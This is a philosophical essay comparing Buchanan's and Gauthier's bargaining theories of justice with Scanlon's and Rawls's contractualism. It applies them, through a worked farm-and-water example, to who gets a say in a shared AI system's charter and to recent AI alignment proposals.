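A defender of Buchanan could answer that the contract comes with an enforcer who punishes anyone who breaks it. In *Beyond Pragmatism*, the last chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan treats obeying a rule as a separate choice from adopting it, with its own burden, and he applies this to every member of society, not just the likeliest offenders. On his view, people are tempted to break even fair terms if they can do so alone and escape punishment. So Gauthier needs the further premise that rational people are disposed to keep fair agreements and refuse unfair ones,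 a disposition he called narrow compliance. The philosophers Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem with it, which Koons (1994) tried to fix in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* by amending the definition. The disposition can also leave a person worse off. A slave who refuses every unfair offer keeps his 2 when he could have had 7, unless his refusal persuades the master to offer something better.

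Even so, Gauthier's reply is persuasive as a claim about the cost of enforcement. In Buchanan's example, the people who agree to a contract violate it in only 0.001 percent of their actions. With the same spending on enforcement, their sons, who never agreed to it and may expect better terms from a new one, violate it in 0.01 percent. Terms imposed on the weak probably require more policing with each generation, and the masters have to pay for it.

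In *Right constraints*, Lehning (1990) pointed out that Gauthier's alternative makes rights the starting point of the agreement rather than its outcome, and asked why a theory of morals by agreement should exempt rights from agreement. He suggested adding an earlier agreement about the starting position. Buchanan doesn't face this objection because his parties agree on rights, but they do so under whatever threats exist at the time.

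### Who gets a veto over a shared AI

A charter for one powerful AI system might be agreed between two companies that could each build it alone and a state that controls the chips both need. Without a charter, the companies would race, guard their models and try to steal each other's, while the state would withhold chips whenever that suited it. The natural distribution is what each party would end up with in that situation. The charter would begin with promises to stop stealing models and withholding chips. It would then assign shares in the system's output, set up enforcement, and specify which later decisions about the system's goals need a majority and which need everyone's agreement.

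Each of the three gets a veto because the others lose something if it stays out. A second state that can't build anything but is good at stealing models could also get in. The others might offer it cheap access in return for leaving their models alone, which repeats the transfer to B. Econlib's *Can a Constitution Limit the State* notes that unanimity gives everyone a veto but also limits holdouts, since anyone who blocks the contract loses its benefits. Someone who expects to do better in anarchy may still receive a side payment.

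Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of unanimity. Under individual unanimity, any group that agrees among itself may go ahead. Under collective unanimity, which Buchanan and Tullock started from, the whole political body must authorize the action. In an existing country, we know roughly who belongs to that body. A new AI charter has no such body, so its founders would have to decide whose consent to seek. Self-interested founders would ask only those whose absence would hurt them, which could leave out a country that can neither build the system nor obstruct it.

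In the farm example, Ana and Ben have no reason to give up 5 each to spare Chandra's well in version (a) or to send him the forecasts in version (b), since they get nothing for it. The Lockean proviso treats these cases differently, but Buchanan's theory gives Chandra no claim in either. A formal right to say no wouldn't help him unless someone made Ana and Ben respect it.

Suppose, however, that Chandra can tap their canal at night. He gains 10, and Ana and Ben lose 8 each. In version (a), the raids move the natural distribution from (60, 45, −30) to (52, 37, −20), with Chandra's utility last. A contract that spares his well and ends the raids gives (55, 40, 0), which is better for all three. In version (b), the raids lead to (52, 37, 10), and a contract that includes the forecasts gives (55, 40, 30). If Ana and Ben lost only 4 each to the raids, they would rather put up with them than accept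 either contract.

The raids count as part of the natural distribution because the raiders gain from them. That distribution results from what people do for their own benefit when there is no agreement, so Chandra wouldn't change it by threatening to do something at a net loss.

In version (a), an existing law could have the same effect as the raids. If the courts already enforce Chandra's right to his well, that right is part of the status quo, and Ana and Ben need his consent to interfere with it. In version (b), he would need a legal right to the forecasts, which few people have. If he has something Ana and Ben want, he could also trade it for a change in the policy, though in version (a) he would be trading to keep his own water.

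Without such a law, Chandra's position depends on his access to the canal. If Ana and Ben later have the AI guard the canal and raids become impossible, the natural distribution in version (a) returns to (60, 45, −30). Ana and Ben would then each gain 5 by dropping the contract, and Chandra would have nothing left to bargain with.

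## Scanlon's principles that no one could reasonably reject

Once the AI guards the canal, Chandra has no claim on Ana and Ben under Buchanan's theory. He does have one under Scanlon's contractualism, because how they may treat him depends on the objections he could raise, whether or not he has the power to stop them. Scanlon first set out the theory in a 1982 essay, "Contractualism and Utilitarianism", and gave the full version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

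### The formula and its parts

Under Scanlon's formula, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles for everyone's behavior that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for agreement. The agreement must be informed and unforced, so it cannot rest on lies or threats. The theory covers only what people owe one another, so Scanlon explains in another way why it is wrong to torture an animal for fun.

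Scanlon tests principles rather than single acts because a general permission affects people even when nobody uses it. Chandra has a reason to object each time the AI draws down his well. He also has a reason to want to know, before he plants, that his neighbours don't feel free to do it. Likewise, a duty to help whenever anybody needs it may be a heavy burden even if helping a stranger once would be easy.

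Politika's *Rightness as Justifiability*, an essay on the theory, lists three limits on the objections that count. One is that an objection must be generic, meaning that anyone in the same position could raise it. Chandra's position is that he depends on water that people upstream control. His *complaint*, meaning his objection to a principle because of the burden it puts on him, has to come from that position and not from his particular tastes.

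An objection must also be individual, so nobody can object on behalf of a group, and personal, meaning that it concerns how the principle would affect the objector. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) explains that the personal requirement rules out direct appeals to the value of things like natural beauty or cultural goods. Scanlon agrees that some of our reasons not to fill the Grand Canyon with trash have nothing to do with what anyone would lose, but he doesn't think those reasons show that the litterer wrongs anybody.

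We then compare the complaints one against one, without adding them up. If a principle burdens me but every alternative would burden somebody else more, I cannot reasonably reject it. Politika's example is an accident in which Peter's injuries are worse than James's. Peter can reject a principle that lets the rescuers treat James first, but James cannot reject one that sends them to the most urgent case.

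Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject, rather than accept, because some people are very generous. A person might reasonably accept a large sacrifice for her neighbours, and it could still be wrong of them to take advantage of her. Gauthier protected such a person by assuming that the bargainers take no interest in one another, whereas Scanlon lets her care about her neighbours and protects her by allowing her to object.

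People who apply this test want to be able to justify themselves to others. Gibbard (2003), in *Reasons to Reject Allowing*, called this ideal "immensely appealing", though he raised questions about the theory. Scanlon found evidence for the motive in his own reaction to Peter Singer's argument that we should give to famine relief. He was troubled more by his failure to respond to starving people's reasons for wanting his help than by the badness of starvation. His account describes people who already take morality seriously, and he had no special argument for a principal who doesn't.

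### A rejection is not a veto

In Scanlon's sense, a person can reasonably reject a principle only if there is some alternative to which nobody has an equally strong objection. A veto requires only power, so a state that controls the chips can block an AI charter for any reason or none. If Ana refuses to sign unless the system always waters her land first, she can stop the deal, but she can't reasonably reject the terms she is blocking. Chandra has a good objection but can't stop the deal because she has no veto.

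The agreement is also hypothetical. Consent doesn't justify what happens to a person if he was deceived or thinks too little of himself, nor is a principle unjustifiable because someone refuses it out of spite. Scanlon imagines people who share a purpose, and *A Unified Moral Terrain?* (Everson 2007) quotes his condition that others could not reasonably reject the principles "insofar as they too have this aim".

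In the 1982 essay, Scanlon said that unforced agreement rules out both coercion and terms that someone accepts only because the other side can hold out longer. This excludes Buchanan's slave contract. It also means that a company cannot show that its AI's terms are justifiable by pointing to the millions of users who clicked "agree" if those users had no alternative.

So the agreement is moral from the start, whereas Gauthier's was not supposed to be. Scanlon puts this more carefully. He argues that a claim about what is reasonable is a claim about whether someone has sufficient reason to reject a principle, and doesn't use the concepts of right and wrong. The moral content enters because we have to consider everyone's reasons and treat them symmetrically.

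### Chandra's complaint

In version (a), the AI draws down Chandra's well. One principle would let people who run a shared system ignore its effects on outsiders. Another would require them to prevent serious harm to outsiders when doing so would burden them only slightly. Compared with the second principle, the first leaves Chandra 30 worse off and Ana and Ben each 5 better off. Chandra's 30 outweighs Ana's 5 and Ben's 5 taken separately, so he can reasonably reject the first principle. A utilitarian would compare his 30 with their combined 10 and also spare the well.

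In version (b), the AI leaves the well alone but withholds forecasts, and the figures are still 30 and 5. If only the size of the loss mattered, the verdict would be the same, and the Lockean proviso's distinction between harming Chandra and failing to help him would make no difference.

But Scanlon's Rescue Principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, makes it wrong not to prevent something "very bad" from happening to someone when a slight or even moderate sacrifice could prevent it. The principle probably covers Chandra if the forecasts warn of flash floods, but probably not if they help him pick a better week to sow.

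Scanlon also thought it wrong to withhold information out of mere indifference when it would save someone a great deal of work on her life's project. Chandra could appeal to that if Ana and Ben lost nothing by sending the forecasts. But they would each lose 5, and they may have other neighbours. If twelve of them wanted the same service on the same terms, Ana would lose all 60 that she gains from the system. She could reasonably reject a principle that sets no limit on what she must give up. That reply is much weaker in version (a), because part of her 60 comes out of other people's wells. I think Chandra's complaint is decisive in (a) but only strong in (b).

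Ana and Ben can still bargain over what is left, as long as nobody could reasonably reject the principle that lets them do so. If the system only put the well at risk, contractualists would disagree about whether to discount Chandra's complaint according to how likely the harm was.

The figures of 30 and 5 are a simplification, because Scanlon does not treat burdens as utilities on a single scale. Chandra might lose 30 because he no longer has drinking water, or because an ornamental fountain he loves has run dry. Only the loss of drinking water gives anyone in his position a weighty reason to object.

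How a principle distributes burdens also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. The person who loses out bears the same material burden under both, but she has a further complaint against the racist principle because it fails to respect her as a person.

Treating complaints as differences in utility can also give a bad result between Ana and Ben. Suppose one policy gives Ana 120 and Ben 0, and another gives Ana 60 and Ben 45. Ben loses 45 under the first and Ana loses 60 under the second, so if we compare only these losses, Ana has the stronger complaint and Ben must accept getting nothing. With two people and two policies, this comparison always favours the policy with the larger total utility.

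To avoid this, a contractualist has to hold that Ben's complaint is stronger because the first policy leaves him with no benefit at all. Scanlon accepted something like this, since he thought that a person in severe pain has a stronger claim to relief than someone in mild pain, even if we could do more for the second person. Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, urged him to give this idea more weight. But applying the idea requires knowing how well off Ana and Ben were at the start, which we can't learn from their zeros. So a program that takes in everyone's utilities and minimizes the largest loss would not be applying Scanlon's theory.

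### Does the test do any work?

An old objection is that the test is circular. Anyone can reasonably reject a principle that permits wrong acts, so we need to know which acts are wrong before we can use the test, and by then we no longer need it.

Contractualists reply that "because it is wrong" isn't an admissible reason for rejecting a principle, since wrongness isn't something that happens to a person. Chandra can complain that his well is dry, but not that drying it is wrong, because we reach that conclusion by weighing his complaint against everyone else's. The same goes for "because it is unfair".

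This reply seems right to me for wells and pain, but it is harder to apply when Chandra says "but it's my water". A property right is itself a moral claim, and contractualists have to justify it by asking which system of ownership nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon hopes to do this for all rights by identifying the interests each one protects and asking whether the burden of protecting them is tolerable. For example, he treats freedom of expression as a set of limits on government that people need in order to speak, hear others and enjoy the broader benefits of free discussion.

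Scanlon now doubts that his method can explain our most basic moral claims. Parfit pointed out that another person might gain more years of life from one of my organs than I would lose by giving it up. If we compare only burdens, I seem to owe him the organ. Scanlon allows that one way out would be to assume some rights from the start, but then the method would not explain those rights.

A related worry is that the test is empty. A review of the book, *What we owe to each other by T. M. Scanlon*, reports that Scanlon saw this himself, since utilitarians presumably also believe that nobody could reasonably reject their view. The test excludes utilitarianism only once we add limits on which reasons count.

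Anyone writing principles for an AI would also have to specify what counts as a reasonable objection. An AI told only to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject would have to decide for itself what is reasonable. It could settle on a utilitarian or a libertarian answer and report in either case that it had complied. The instruction becomes useful when it comes with a list of the burdens that count, such as losing water, income, privacy or control of one's land, and a rule that "this is wrong" does not count as one.

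### Counting people

Scanlon meant his best-known example to show why we shouldn't add up complaints. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and equipment has fallen on his arm. His injury won't get worse, but he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, with an hour left to play. Most philosophers think we should rescue Jones. But when Bertram (2006) posted the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup* during that summer's tournament, he remarked that it failed as an appeal to commonly held convictions.

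Scanlon can explain why. Each viewer would miss fifteen minutes of football, which is a much weaker complaint than that of a man receiving shocks for an hour. The viewers' disappointments don't add up to a stronger complaint, because nobody experiences the total. The same reasoning would protect Chandra if seven farms shared the AI. The utilitarian would then drain his well, because sparing it would make them lose 35 in total, more than the 30 he would lose. The contractualist would still spare it, because he would compare Chandra's 30 with the 5 that each farm would lose.

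But sometimes the number of people clearly seems to matter. The philosopher John Taurek described a case in which five swimmers are stranded on one rock and a sixth on another. The tide is rising, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. All six have the same complaint against being left to drown. If complaints cannot be added, the best principle might be to toss a coin, since that gives everyone an even chance.

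Scanlon answered that numbers can break ties. With one swimmer on each rock, the two claims balance and the lifeguard may go either way. If we add a second swimmer to the first rock and the lifeguard tosses a coin to decide, he acts as if she weren't there. She can object to that on her own behalf, so he should go to the first rock. Critics such as Michael Otsuka doubt that this avoids adding people's claims together. On its own, the extra swimmer's claim could only balance the claim of the swimmer on the other rock, so it decides the matter only in combination with the claim of the person beside her.

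The tie-break also doesn't help when the burdens are unequal. Politika mentions a choice between saving ten people from a severe handicap and saving one from death. Scanlon suggested that the number of people affected may matter in such cases too, if the smaller burden isn't much smaller than the larger one.

Parfit tried to show that the problem is more serious, using cases in which the burdens are very different. In one, Jack and many other people will die at 30. Doctors can give Jack forty more years or give everyone, including Jack, five more. If we compare complaints person by person, Jack's claim to forty years outweighs anyone else's claim to five, even if there are a million others. Parfit called this conclusion clearly false. He thought utilitarians were right to count people but wrong to ignore how benefits are distributed. He also thought it right to save Jones, but he would explain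 this by how badly off Jones is.

Scanlon changed his view in response to arguments like this, conceding in his essay in Stepanians and Frauchiger's volume that he had excluded numbers too hastily. On his revised view, only a personal reason can justify rejecting a principle, but the number of people on the other side can make the rejection unreasonable. If a rescuer can save either five people or twenty, none of the five could reasonably insist on a principle that favours them. Jones can still insist on being rescued, because the viewers' reasons are so different in kind from his.

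On Scanlon's old view, a complaint failed only if someone else had a stronger one, and one could at least try to compare the two. On his revised view, one has to judge whether a reason is sufficient given all the opposing reasons. He admits that such judgments look more like moral judgments and offer less clear guidance.

An AI's designers would have the same choice. They could program the strict version, in which the system picks the policy whose largest individual complaint is smallest. Its results would be easy to check, but a hospital that used it would treat Jack and let a million people die at 30. The later version avoids this, but someone has to specify which burdens can be added together to outweigh which others. That question comes up constantly for a system with many users, because nearly every safeguard for one person slightly burdens many others. I would want the charter to state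 that small inconveniences never add up to a reason for leaving someone in severe pain, and to let people decide the closer cases.

### How much "reasonable" settles

The remaining objection is that "reasonable" is too vague to settle anything. Critics have worried both that no principle would pass the test and that too many would.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel feared that no principle of aid would pass Scanlon's test. In a world as unequal as ours, any such principle may require too much of the rich, from their point of view, or do too little for the destitute, from theirs. Each side could then reasonably reject whatever the other proposed. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argued instead that Scanlon's reasoning leads to a very demanding principle, that we must make even great sacrifices to prevent something much worse from happening to others. She thought this might be the right conclusion,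 given how many people are in desperate need.

Scanlon replies that people could reject a principle that made them weigh everyone's benefits and burdens before every choice, because they could not get on with their lives while following it. That reply is somewhat weaker for a shared AI, which could do the weighing for Ana and Ben, though they would still bear the burdens of whatever it decided.

Adams (2001) considered the opposite possibility, that several sets of principles might each be impossible to reasonably reject. The formula still works if an act counts as wrong only when every such set forbids it. One acceptable set might require Ana and Ben to leave Chandra's well alone, while another might let them use it if they piped in replacement water. No acceptable set would let them take the water and give him nothing, so doing that would be wrong. Adams left open whether the sets would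 overlap enough to give us a useful morality.

This suggests using the test to rule out policies for a shared AI, since several will often pass. The charter would also have to say who decides what counts as reasonable. Ana and Ben shouldn't decide alone, because they will tend to feel their own 5 more keenly than Chandra's 30. Chandra knows better than they do what it is like to run out of water in August, though his consent is not what would make a principle justifiable.

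## Is bargaining power morally arbitrary?

Buchanan and Scanlon disagree about whether Chandra's claim on his neighbours should depend on his power to make trouble for them. Behind the disagreement is a long-standing charge against bargaining, that it rewards people for advantages that have nothing to do with what anyone owes them. Applied to a shared AI, the argument goes like this:

1. What each principal gets from a bargain varies with its fallback and its bargaining skill.
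2. Fallbacks and skill depend largely on luck, past injustice or the capacity to harm others.
3. If a distribution depends on such things, pointing to them does not justify it to the people who get less.
4. So the fact that the principals bargained their way to a target for the AI does not, on its own, justify that target.

The argument implies only that "this is what we bargained" is not a sufficient answer to someone who did badly. The target may still be a good one, and it does not follow that everybody should get the same.

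### What a better fallback buys

Suppose again that Ana would have 40 without an agreement and Ben would still have 0. The AI can do what it could before, and Ben has done nothing differently.

| Rule | Ana's fallback is 0 | Ana's fallback is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | (60, 45) | (80, 30) |
| Minimax relative concession | (72, 36) | (84, 27) |
| Equal gains | (48, 48) | (74, 34) |
| Best result for the worse-off party | (48, 48) | (48, 48) |
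| Largest sum | (120, 0) | (120, 0) |

Ben loses a third of his share under the Nash solution. He loses nearly as much under the equal-gains rule, even though it sounds the most egalitarian of the three bargaining rules. That rule equalizes gains over each person's fallback, and Ana's fallback has gone up. The last two rules ignore fallbacks.

Need also affects the outcome, and can leave the needier person with less. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, imagines Marty and Mary, who will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it. Marty is desperate for some money and Mary hardly cares, so she holds out for $75 and he accepts $25. Nash's rule gives the same split if each dollar is worth the same to Mary and Marty's utility is the cube root of what he receives, so that his first few dollars matter far more to him than later ones.

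Contractarians can accept most of this. Gauthier removes differences in skill by making his bargainers equally rational, but he can't remove the fallback (what each would get without an agreement), because mutual advantage is measured against it. If Ana could get 100 alone, every mutually advantageous policy would have to give her at least 100, leaving Ben at most 15. The dispute is over whether it matters morally that the outcome depends on the fallback.

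### Trumpets and talents

In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used game theory to divide the evenings between two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who disturb each other when they both play. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather have both playing at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Luke therefore loses more if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's method gave Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

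Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, objected to this method by changing the instruments. If Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, the method lets him drum whenever he likes. Rawls thought the method lacked a starting point "acceptable from a moral point of view", and he cited the economist Amartya Sen's argument that Nash's solution has a similar defect.

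Rawls compared dividing things by threat advantage to trial by combat. A fight does rank the competing claims, but people accept principles of justice to avoid "the appeal to force and cunning", so ranking claims by people's ability to intimidate cannot be a principle of justice.

Rawls's argument about talents goes further, because a talented person need not threaten anyone. He held that nobody deserves greater natural ability or a better start in life. He was more cautious about effort, calling it "problematic" to say that we deserve the character that lets us develop our abilities, since character depends so much on family and circumstance. He thought the natural distribution of talents is neither just nor unjust, but the way institutions deal with it can be either. This is why he required inequalities to benefit the worst-off. Behind his veil of ignorance, the parties have "no basis for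 bargaining in the usual sense", because nobody knows which terms would benefit them.

*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes passages from Rawls's later books where Rawls wanted a fair agreement to eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. He measured mutual advantage from an equal division and rejected measuring it from people's present situations in a society where luck has made property very unequal.

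A company that owns most of the chips may have invested wisely, started early by accident or profited from a ban on exports to its rivals. It has the same bargaining power in all three cases. The claim that bargaining power is "largely" morally arbitrary is therefore empirical. Somebody would have to check it case by case, and the bargaining process doesn't include that step.

### Barry's contrast

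In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the political theorist Brian Barry sorted accounts of justice into two kinds. The first, which he called justice as mutual advantage, holds that justice arises because everybody gains from constraints on the pursuit of self-interest. The second connects justice with impartiality. Barry favored the second, and Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997) describes his view of justice as a concern for others that does not depend on needing them.

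Barry's next volume, *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), adopted Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection. According to Cross's *A Theory of Impartial Justice* (2001), Barry dropped Rawls's veil because he thought people who don't know their own circumstances can't really agree to anything. Without the veil, Ben knows who he is and can say how the terms affect him. Requiring agreement then rules out an arrangement that benefits 95 percent of people at the expense of the other 5 percent.

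According to Cross, Barry assumed that human beings are morally equal and that inequalities must be justifiable to whoever gets the least. The second assumption is very close to the third step of the argument against bargaining, so Barry doesn't prove that step. When the philosopher Matt Matravers pressed him on this, Barry agreed that his theory sets out what follows for people who already accept fundamental equality. Scanlon's requirement that the agreement be unforced builds in a similar assumption.

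### Does the proviso clean the fallback?

Gauthier's first defence is his proviso, which forbids people to gain by making others worse off. He accepts that a bargain alone does not ensure an impartial outcome, writing that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position" (quoted in Lehning).

The defence mostly succeeds against threats, as it did when Ana drained Ben's pond. The proviso's implications for Matthew and Luke are less clear, because each would have had quiet evenings to play in if the other did not exist. Each man makes the other worse off by playing, but would make himself worse off by stopping.

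The proviso does not correct for luck. Suppose Ana's 40 comes from a spring that, by luck, rises on her side of the fence. She has harmed nobody, so she keeps it, and under the Nash solution Ben gets 30 instead of 45 because of where the spring is. Lehning points out that Gauthier intended this kind of result, because the proviso takes account of real differences between people.

Gauthier denied that the differences are arbitrary in any sense that matters. Even without other people, each of us would use our own body and mind to get what we want. He called this a basis "in no way arbitrary" for judging whether others have made us better or worse off. In *The Archimedean Point* (1986), a chapter of *Morals by Agreement*, he imagined an ideal chooser who doesn't know her own preferences, and argued that she too would pick the proviso. He hid her capacities from her only because knowing them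 would tempt her to favour herself. Under the rule she chooses, the owner of the spring may profit.

This argument is good when applied to people's natural abilities but much weaker when applied to data centres. A farmer alone in the world would still have her strength, but a company alone would have no chips, because it depends on suppliers, power stations and courts that enforce its contracts. Gauthier can defend property in such things by showing that exclusive ownership benefits everyone, but then each holding needs that defence, and the owner can no longer justify it by saying "I would have had this without you".

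Gauthier and Rawls disagree about what the parties are dividing. Gauthier sets aside what each could get alone and divides only the surplus. According to Lehning, Rawls thought it made no sense to estimate how well off people would have been outside society and adjust their shares accordingly. If Ana's fallback is 40, then at (60, 45) she gains 20 from the agreement and Ben gains 45, so on Gauthier's view she has conceded far too much. Someone who looks at the totals would say that her fallback gives her a complaint only against terms that leave her with less than 40, and here she has 60.

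Where the 40 came from seems to matter, even to a contractualist. If Ana spent ten years digging irrigation channels, she can object to a principle that treats the proceeds as common property, because it would impose a real burden on anyone in her position. If she merely owns the land with the spring, she has a much weaker case for moving Ben from 45 to 30.

### By whose standard is it arbitrary?

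Contractarians also reply, more fundamentally, that the argument begs the question. Calling a bargaining advantage morally arbitrary already requires a moral standard for which advantages count, and the agreement is supposed to supply that standard. Moore, in *Gauthier contractarian morality*, quotes Gauthier's aim of generating morality "from the non-moral premises of rational choice".

The word "arbitrary" can also mean either undeserved or unjustified. As Nozick argued in reply to Rawls, someone may be entitled to a thing without deserving it. If a job applicant gets a higher salary because she has a second offer, few people would call the salary unjust for that reason alone, even though she may have got the offer by luck. If everything that depended on luck were unjustified, hardly any transaction would be justified.

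Rawls can answer the salary example. He agreed that people are entitled to what a fair system of rules promises them, but he was asking which rules to have, and an entitlement under the rules can't settle that. The target of a shared AI can resemble either a salary or a rule. A scheduling assistant for two firms is one contract among many, and they can bargain over it as they do over rent. A system that allocates a region's water is much closer to the rules themselves, so the charge of arbitrariness applies fully.

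The charge of begging the question succeeds against anyone who hopes to refute Gauthier from neutral premises, and Barry in effect concedes this to Matravers. But a contractarian who relies on this charge can't then tell Ben that his 30 is just in any sense that gives Ben a reason beyond his own interest to accept it. Gauthier wants to say this, since he calls the outcome of his bargain impartial. Buchanan can accept the whole argument and gives up less by doing so, because he never claimed that the status quo was good.

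He must also accept that justice doesn't protect people with nothing to trade. Stark cites Hume's example of rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that justice would not restrain us. On a pure bargaining view, anyone the builders of an AI don't need is in the same position. The view is consistent, but people who find it intolerable have good reason to doubt that justice is only agreement among the strong.

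### Giving the powerful a reason

Suppose Ana's fallback is 50 and the policy that is best for the worse-off party gives her 48. She does better by walking away. A contractarian will object that standards like this one, which ignore power, require the powerful to accept a loss and give them no reason to do so.

Barry found the demand behind this objection absurd. Cross's epigraph is Barry's complaint about writers who expect a theory of justice to "pick people up by the scruff of the neck". But Barry did think a theory must connect with some human motive, and he relied on the desire to live under rules that others can freely accept. Ana may have that desire. If she doesn't, Barry can still say that she is acting unjustly, though he can't make her stop.

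He also turned the objection around by pointing out that self-interest gives people a reason to sign an agreement and then, once everybody else has signed, a reason to cheat where they won't be caught. Gauthier replied that people do better in the long run if others find them trustworthy, and that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff thought the outcome depends on how widespread the cheating becomes, which no theory can predict, so compliance is a problem for both sides.

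Mutual advantage gives the very strongest no reason to accept rules either because, as Stark explains, those who can simply dominate the rest would lose by accepting any. The contractarian has an advantage only with parties who are strong enough to walk away but still need the others. That group is large and important, and it probably includes most companies and states that would consider sharing an AI.

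The practical version of the point is harder to dismiss. If the companies that hold the computing power reject a target, nobody will build a system that pursues it, and it won't help Ben or Chandra, however justifiable it is.

This is true, but it supports less than the powerful usually ask for. With a fallback of 50, Ana gains from any policy worth more than 50 to her. At (50, 47.5) she no longer loses by joining, and Ben gives up only half a unit compared with (48, 48). The Nash solution would give her 85 and leave him about 26. The need to get the system built therefore justifies a small concession, but the other 21 units Ben gives up need some other defence. Ana may hold out for them anyway, and Ben may have to give in, which would explain why he signed but would not show him that the terms are fair.

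"It won't be built" is also not a threat to everyone. In version (a) of the farm example, Chandra is 30 better off if the system never runs. The threat is more serious when the refusing party can build a system alone, because the alternative to sharing is then an AI that pursues only that party's goals. Outsiders might reasonably prefer a lopsided charter to that.

### What else a bargain can do

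Even if bargaining from unequal power doesn't justify a target, principals may still have good reasons to bargain. Negotiation can show what people want and stop them from fighting.

Bargaining is acceptable in both traditions as a way to discover preferences. Buchanan relies on it most, because people's acceptance of a change is his only evidence that it is an improvement. A contractualist also needs the information, because she can't compare Ben's complaint with Ana's without knowing what each policy would do to them, and Ben probably knows more about his own farm than an engineer does.

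But bargaining is an unreliable way to do this. If Ana's fallback is really 0 and she convinces Ben that it is 40, her share under the Nash solution rises from 60 to 80, so she gains by lying about one of the facts the process should reveal. Honest negotiators also make mistakes. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, review research showing that negotiators overestimate the strength of their arguments and the fairness of their positions, and can still misunderstand the other side after the talks end. Commenting on a psychological model in which moral judgment approximates what people would agree to, they object that a comprehensive theory must also ask whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just. A bargain also reveals nothing about the wishes of people who take no part in it, such as Chandra, so someone has to ask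 them separately.

The idea of bargaining as peacemaking belongs mainly to the tradition from Hobbes to Buchanan. The contract that ends Chandra's raids on the canal is an example, because all three neighbours can sign it without agreeing about who was in the right. Contractualists can also welcome the truce, since continued raids would burden each neighbour more than the truce does. But they will add that Chandra's complaint about his well still stands after he signs, and that he may raise it again later. Rawls called an arrangement that rests on a balance of power a *modus vivendi*, and he thought it unstable because either side will reopen it when the balance shifts.

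The traditions disagree about whether a bargain justifies its own terms. Buchanan thinks an actual bargain does, and Gauthier thinks only an ideal one does. Rawls, Barry and Scanlon deny that a bargain based on people's actual power justifies its terms.

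## Which foundation AI alignment proposals actually use

Researchers who want AI systems to follow terms that many people could agree on usually call their approach contractualist. We can't tell from that label how such a system would treat Chandra, since he would fare very differently under Buchanan's theory than under Scanlon's. It is more useful to look at why these researchers value agreement and what they would have the system calculate.

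### Agreement without a bargaining model

Gabriel's 2020 paper started much of this work. He wants agreement because he worries that some people would otherwise impose their values on others. That worry is hard even to state in a theory of mutual advantage, because an arrangement can benefit both sides and still be domination, as in Buchanan's slave contract. Gabriel's reason for wanting agreement therefore puts him closer to Rawls and Scanlon.

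In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that developers have to justify an AI's conduct to the people it affects and should align it with principles that come out of a fair process. Someone can have a claim without having anything to trade, so this proposal also belongs on the Kantian side.

In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic sets out the conduct and values it wants from its Claude models. Among many other aims, it wants Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a wide variety of stakeholders could reasonably accept. This is close to Scanlon's formula, but the test is what people could accept instead of what they could reject, so it gives very generous people less protection. The aim still rests on justifiability rather than mutual advantage.

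*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is harder to place because it uses the vocabulary of both traditions. It criticizes what it calls the preferentist approach, which treats people's values as preferences and aligned AI as a machine for satisfying them. With several principals, this approach has the AI maximize their combined preferences, which in the farm example could mean (120, 0). The paper also objects that developers commonly add up ratings of chatbot replies as if they were preferences, although someone who rates a reply as harmful is applying a standard, not reporting what she would like all things considered.

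"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than with human preferences. All relevant stakeholders would negotiate and agree to these standards, which should "promote mutual benefit and limit harm".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the words "negotiate" and "mutual benefit", as Gauthier would, but they favour agreement partly because it respects the individuality of persons, which is a Kantian reason. They also doubt that a utility function can represent what people value, since some values may not share a common scale. The Nash solution maximises the product of people's utility gains, so nobody could compute it without utilities. Their standards look more like principles that people defend to one another with reasons.

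Their proposal still depends on who counts as a relevant stakeholder. Chandra counts if being affected is enough, but not if a stakeholder must be someone whose cooperation the system needs. They expect a variety of AI systems, each with its own standards. That would avoid some of these arguments, since two households can have two assistants, but Ana and Ben can't settle how to divide their water by using separate assistants.

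### Resource-rational contractualism

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes the most precise proposal. Its twelve authors include Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Levine and colleagues argue that an AI that affects many people can't bring them together before each decision, so it needs efficient ways to estimate what they would agree to. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time, information and computing power.

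The paper gives Gabriel's reason for wanting agreement, that it stops one party from imposing its view on the others. But it defines a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents freely join because each expects to do better than with her best outside option. The only moral condition is that nobody may deceive, manipulate or coerce anyone. This is contractarianism, though the paper calls it contractualism. A footnote lists Scanlon's test, "cannot be reasonably rejected", as a different objective that one could adopt, alongside total benefit, and adds that much of the framework would survive the change.

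The ban on coercion rules out some of what Gauthier's proviso rules out. It would stop Ana from threatening to drain Ben's pond unless he accepts her terms, but it doesn't correct for the spring that happens to rise on her land, which gives her a better outside option without any coercion.

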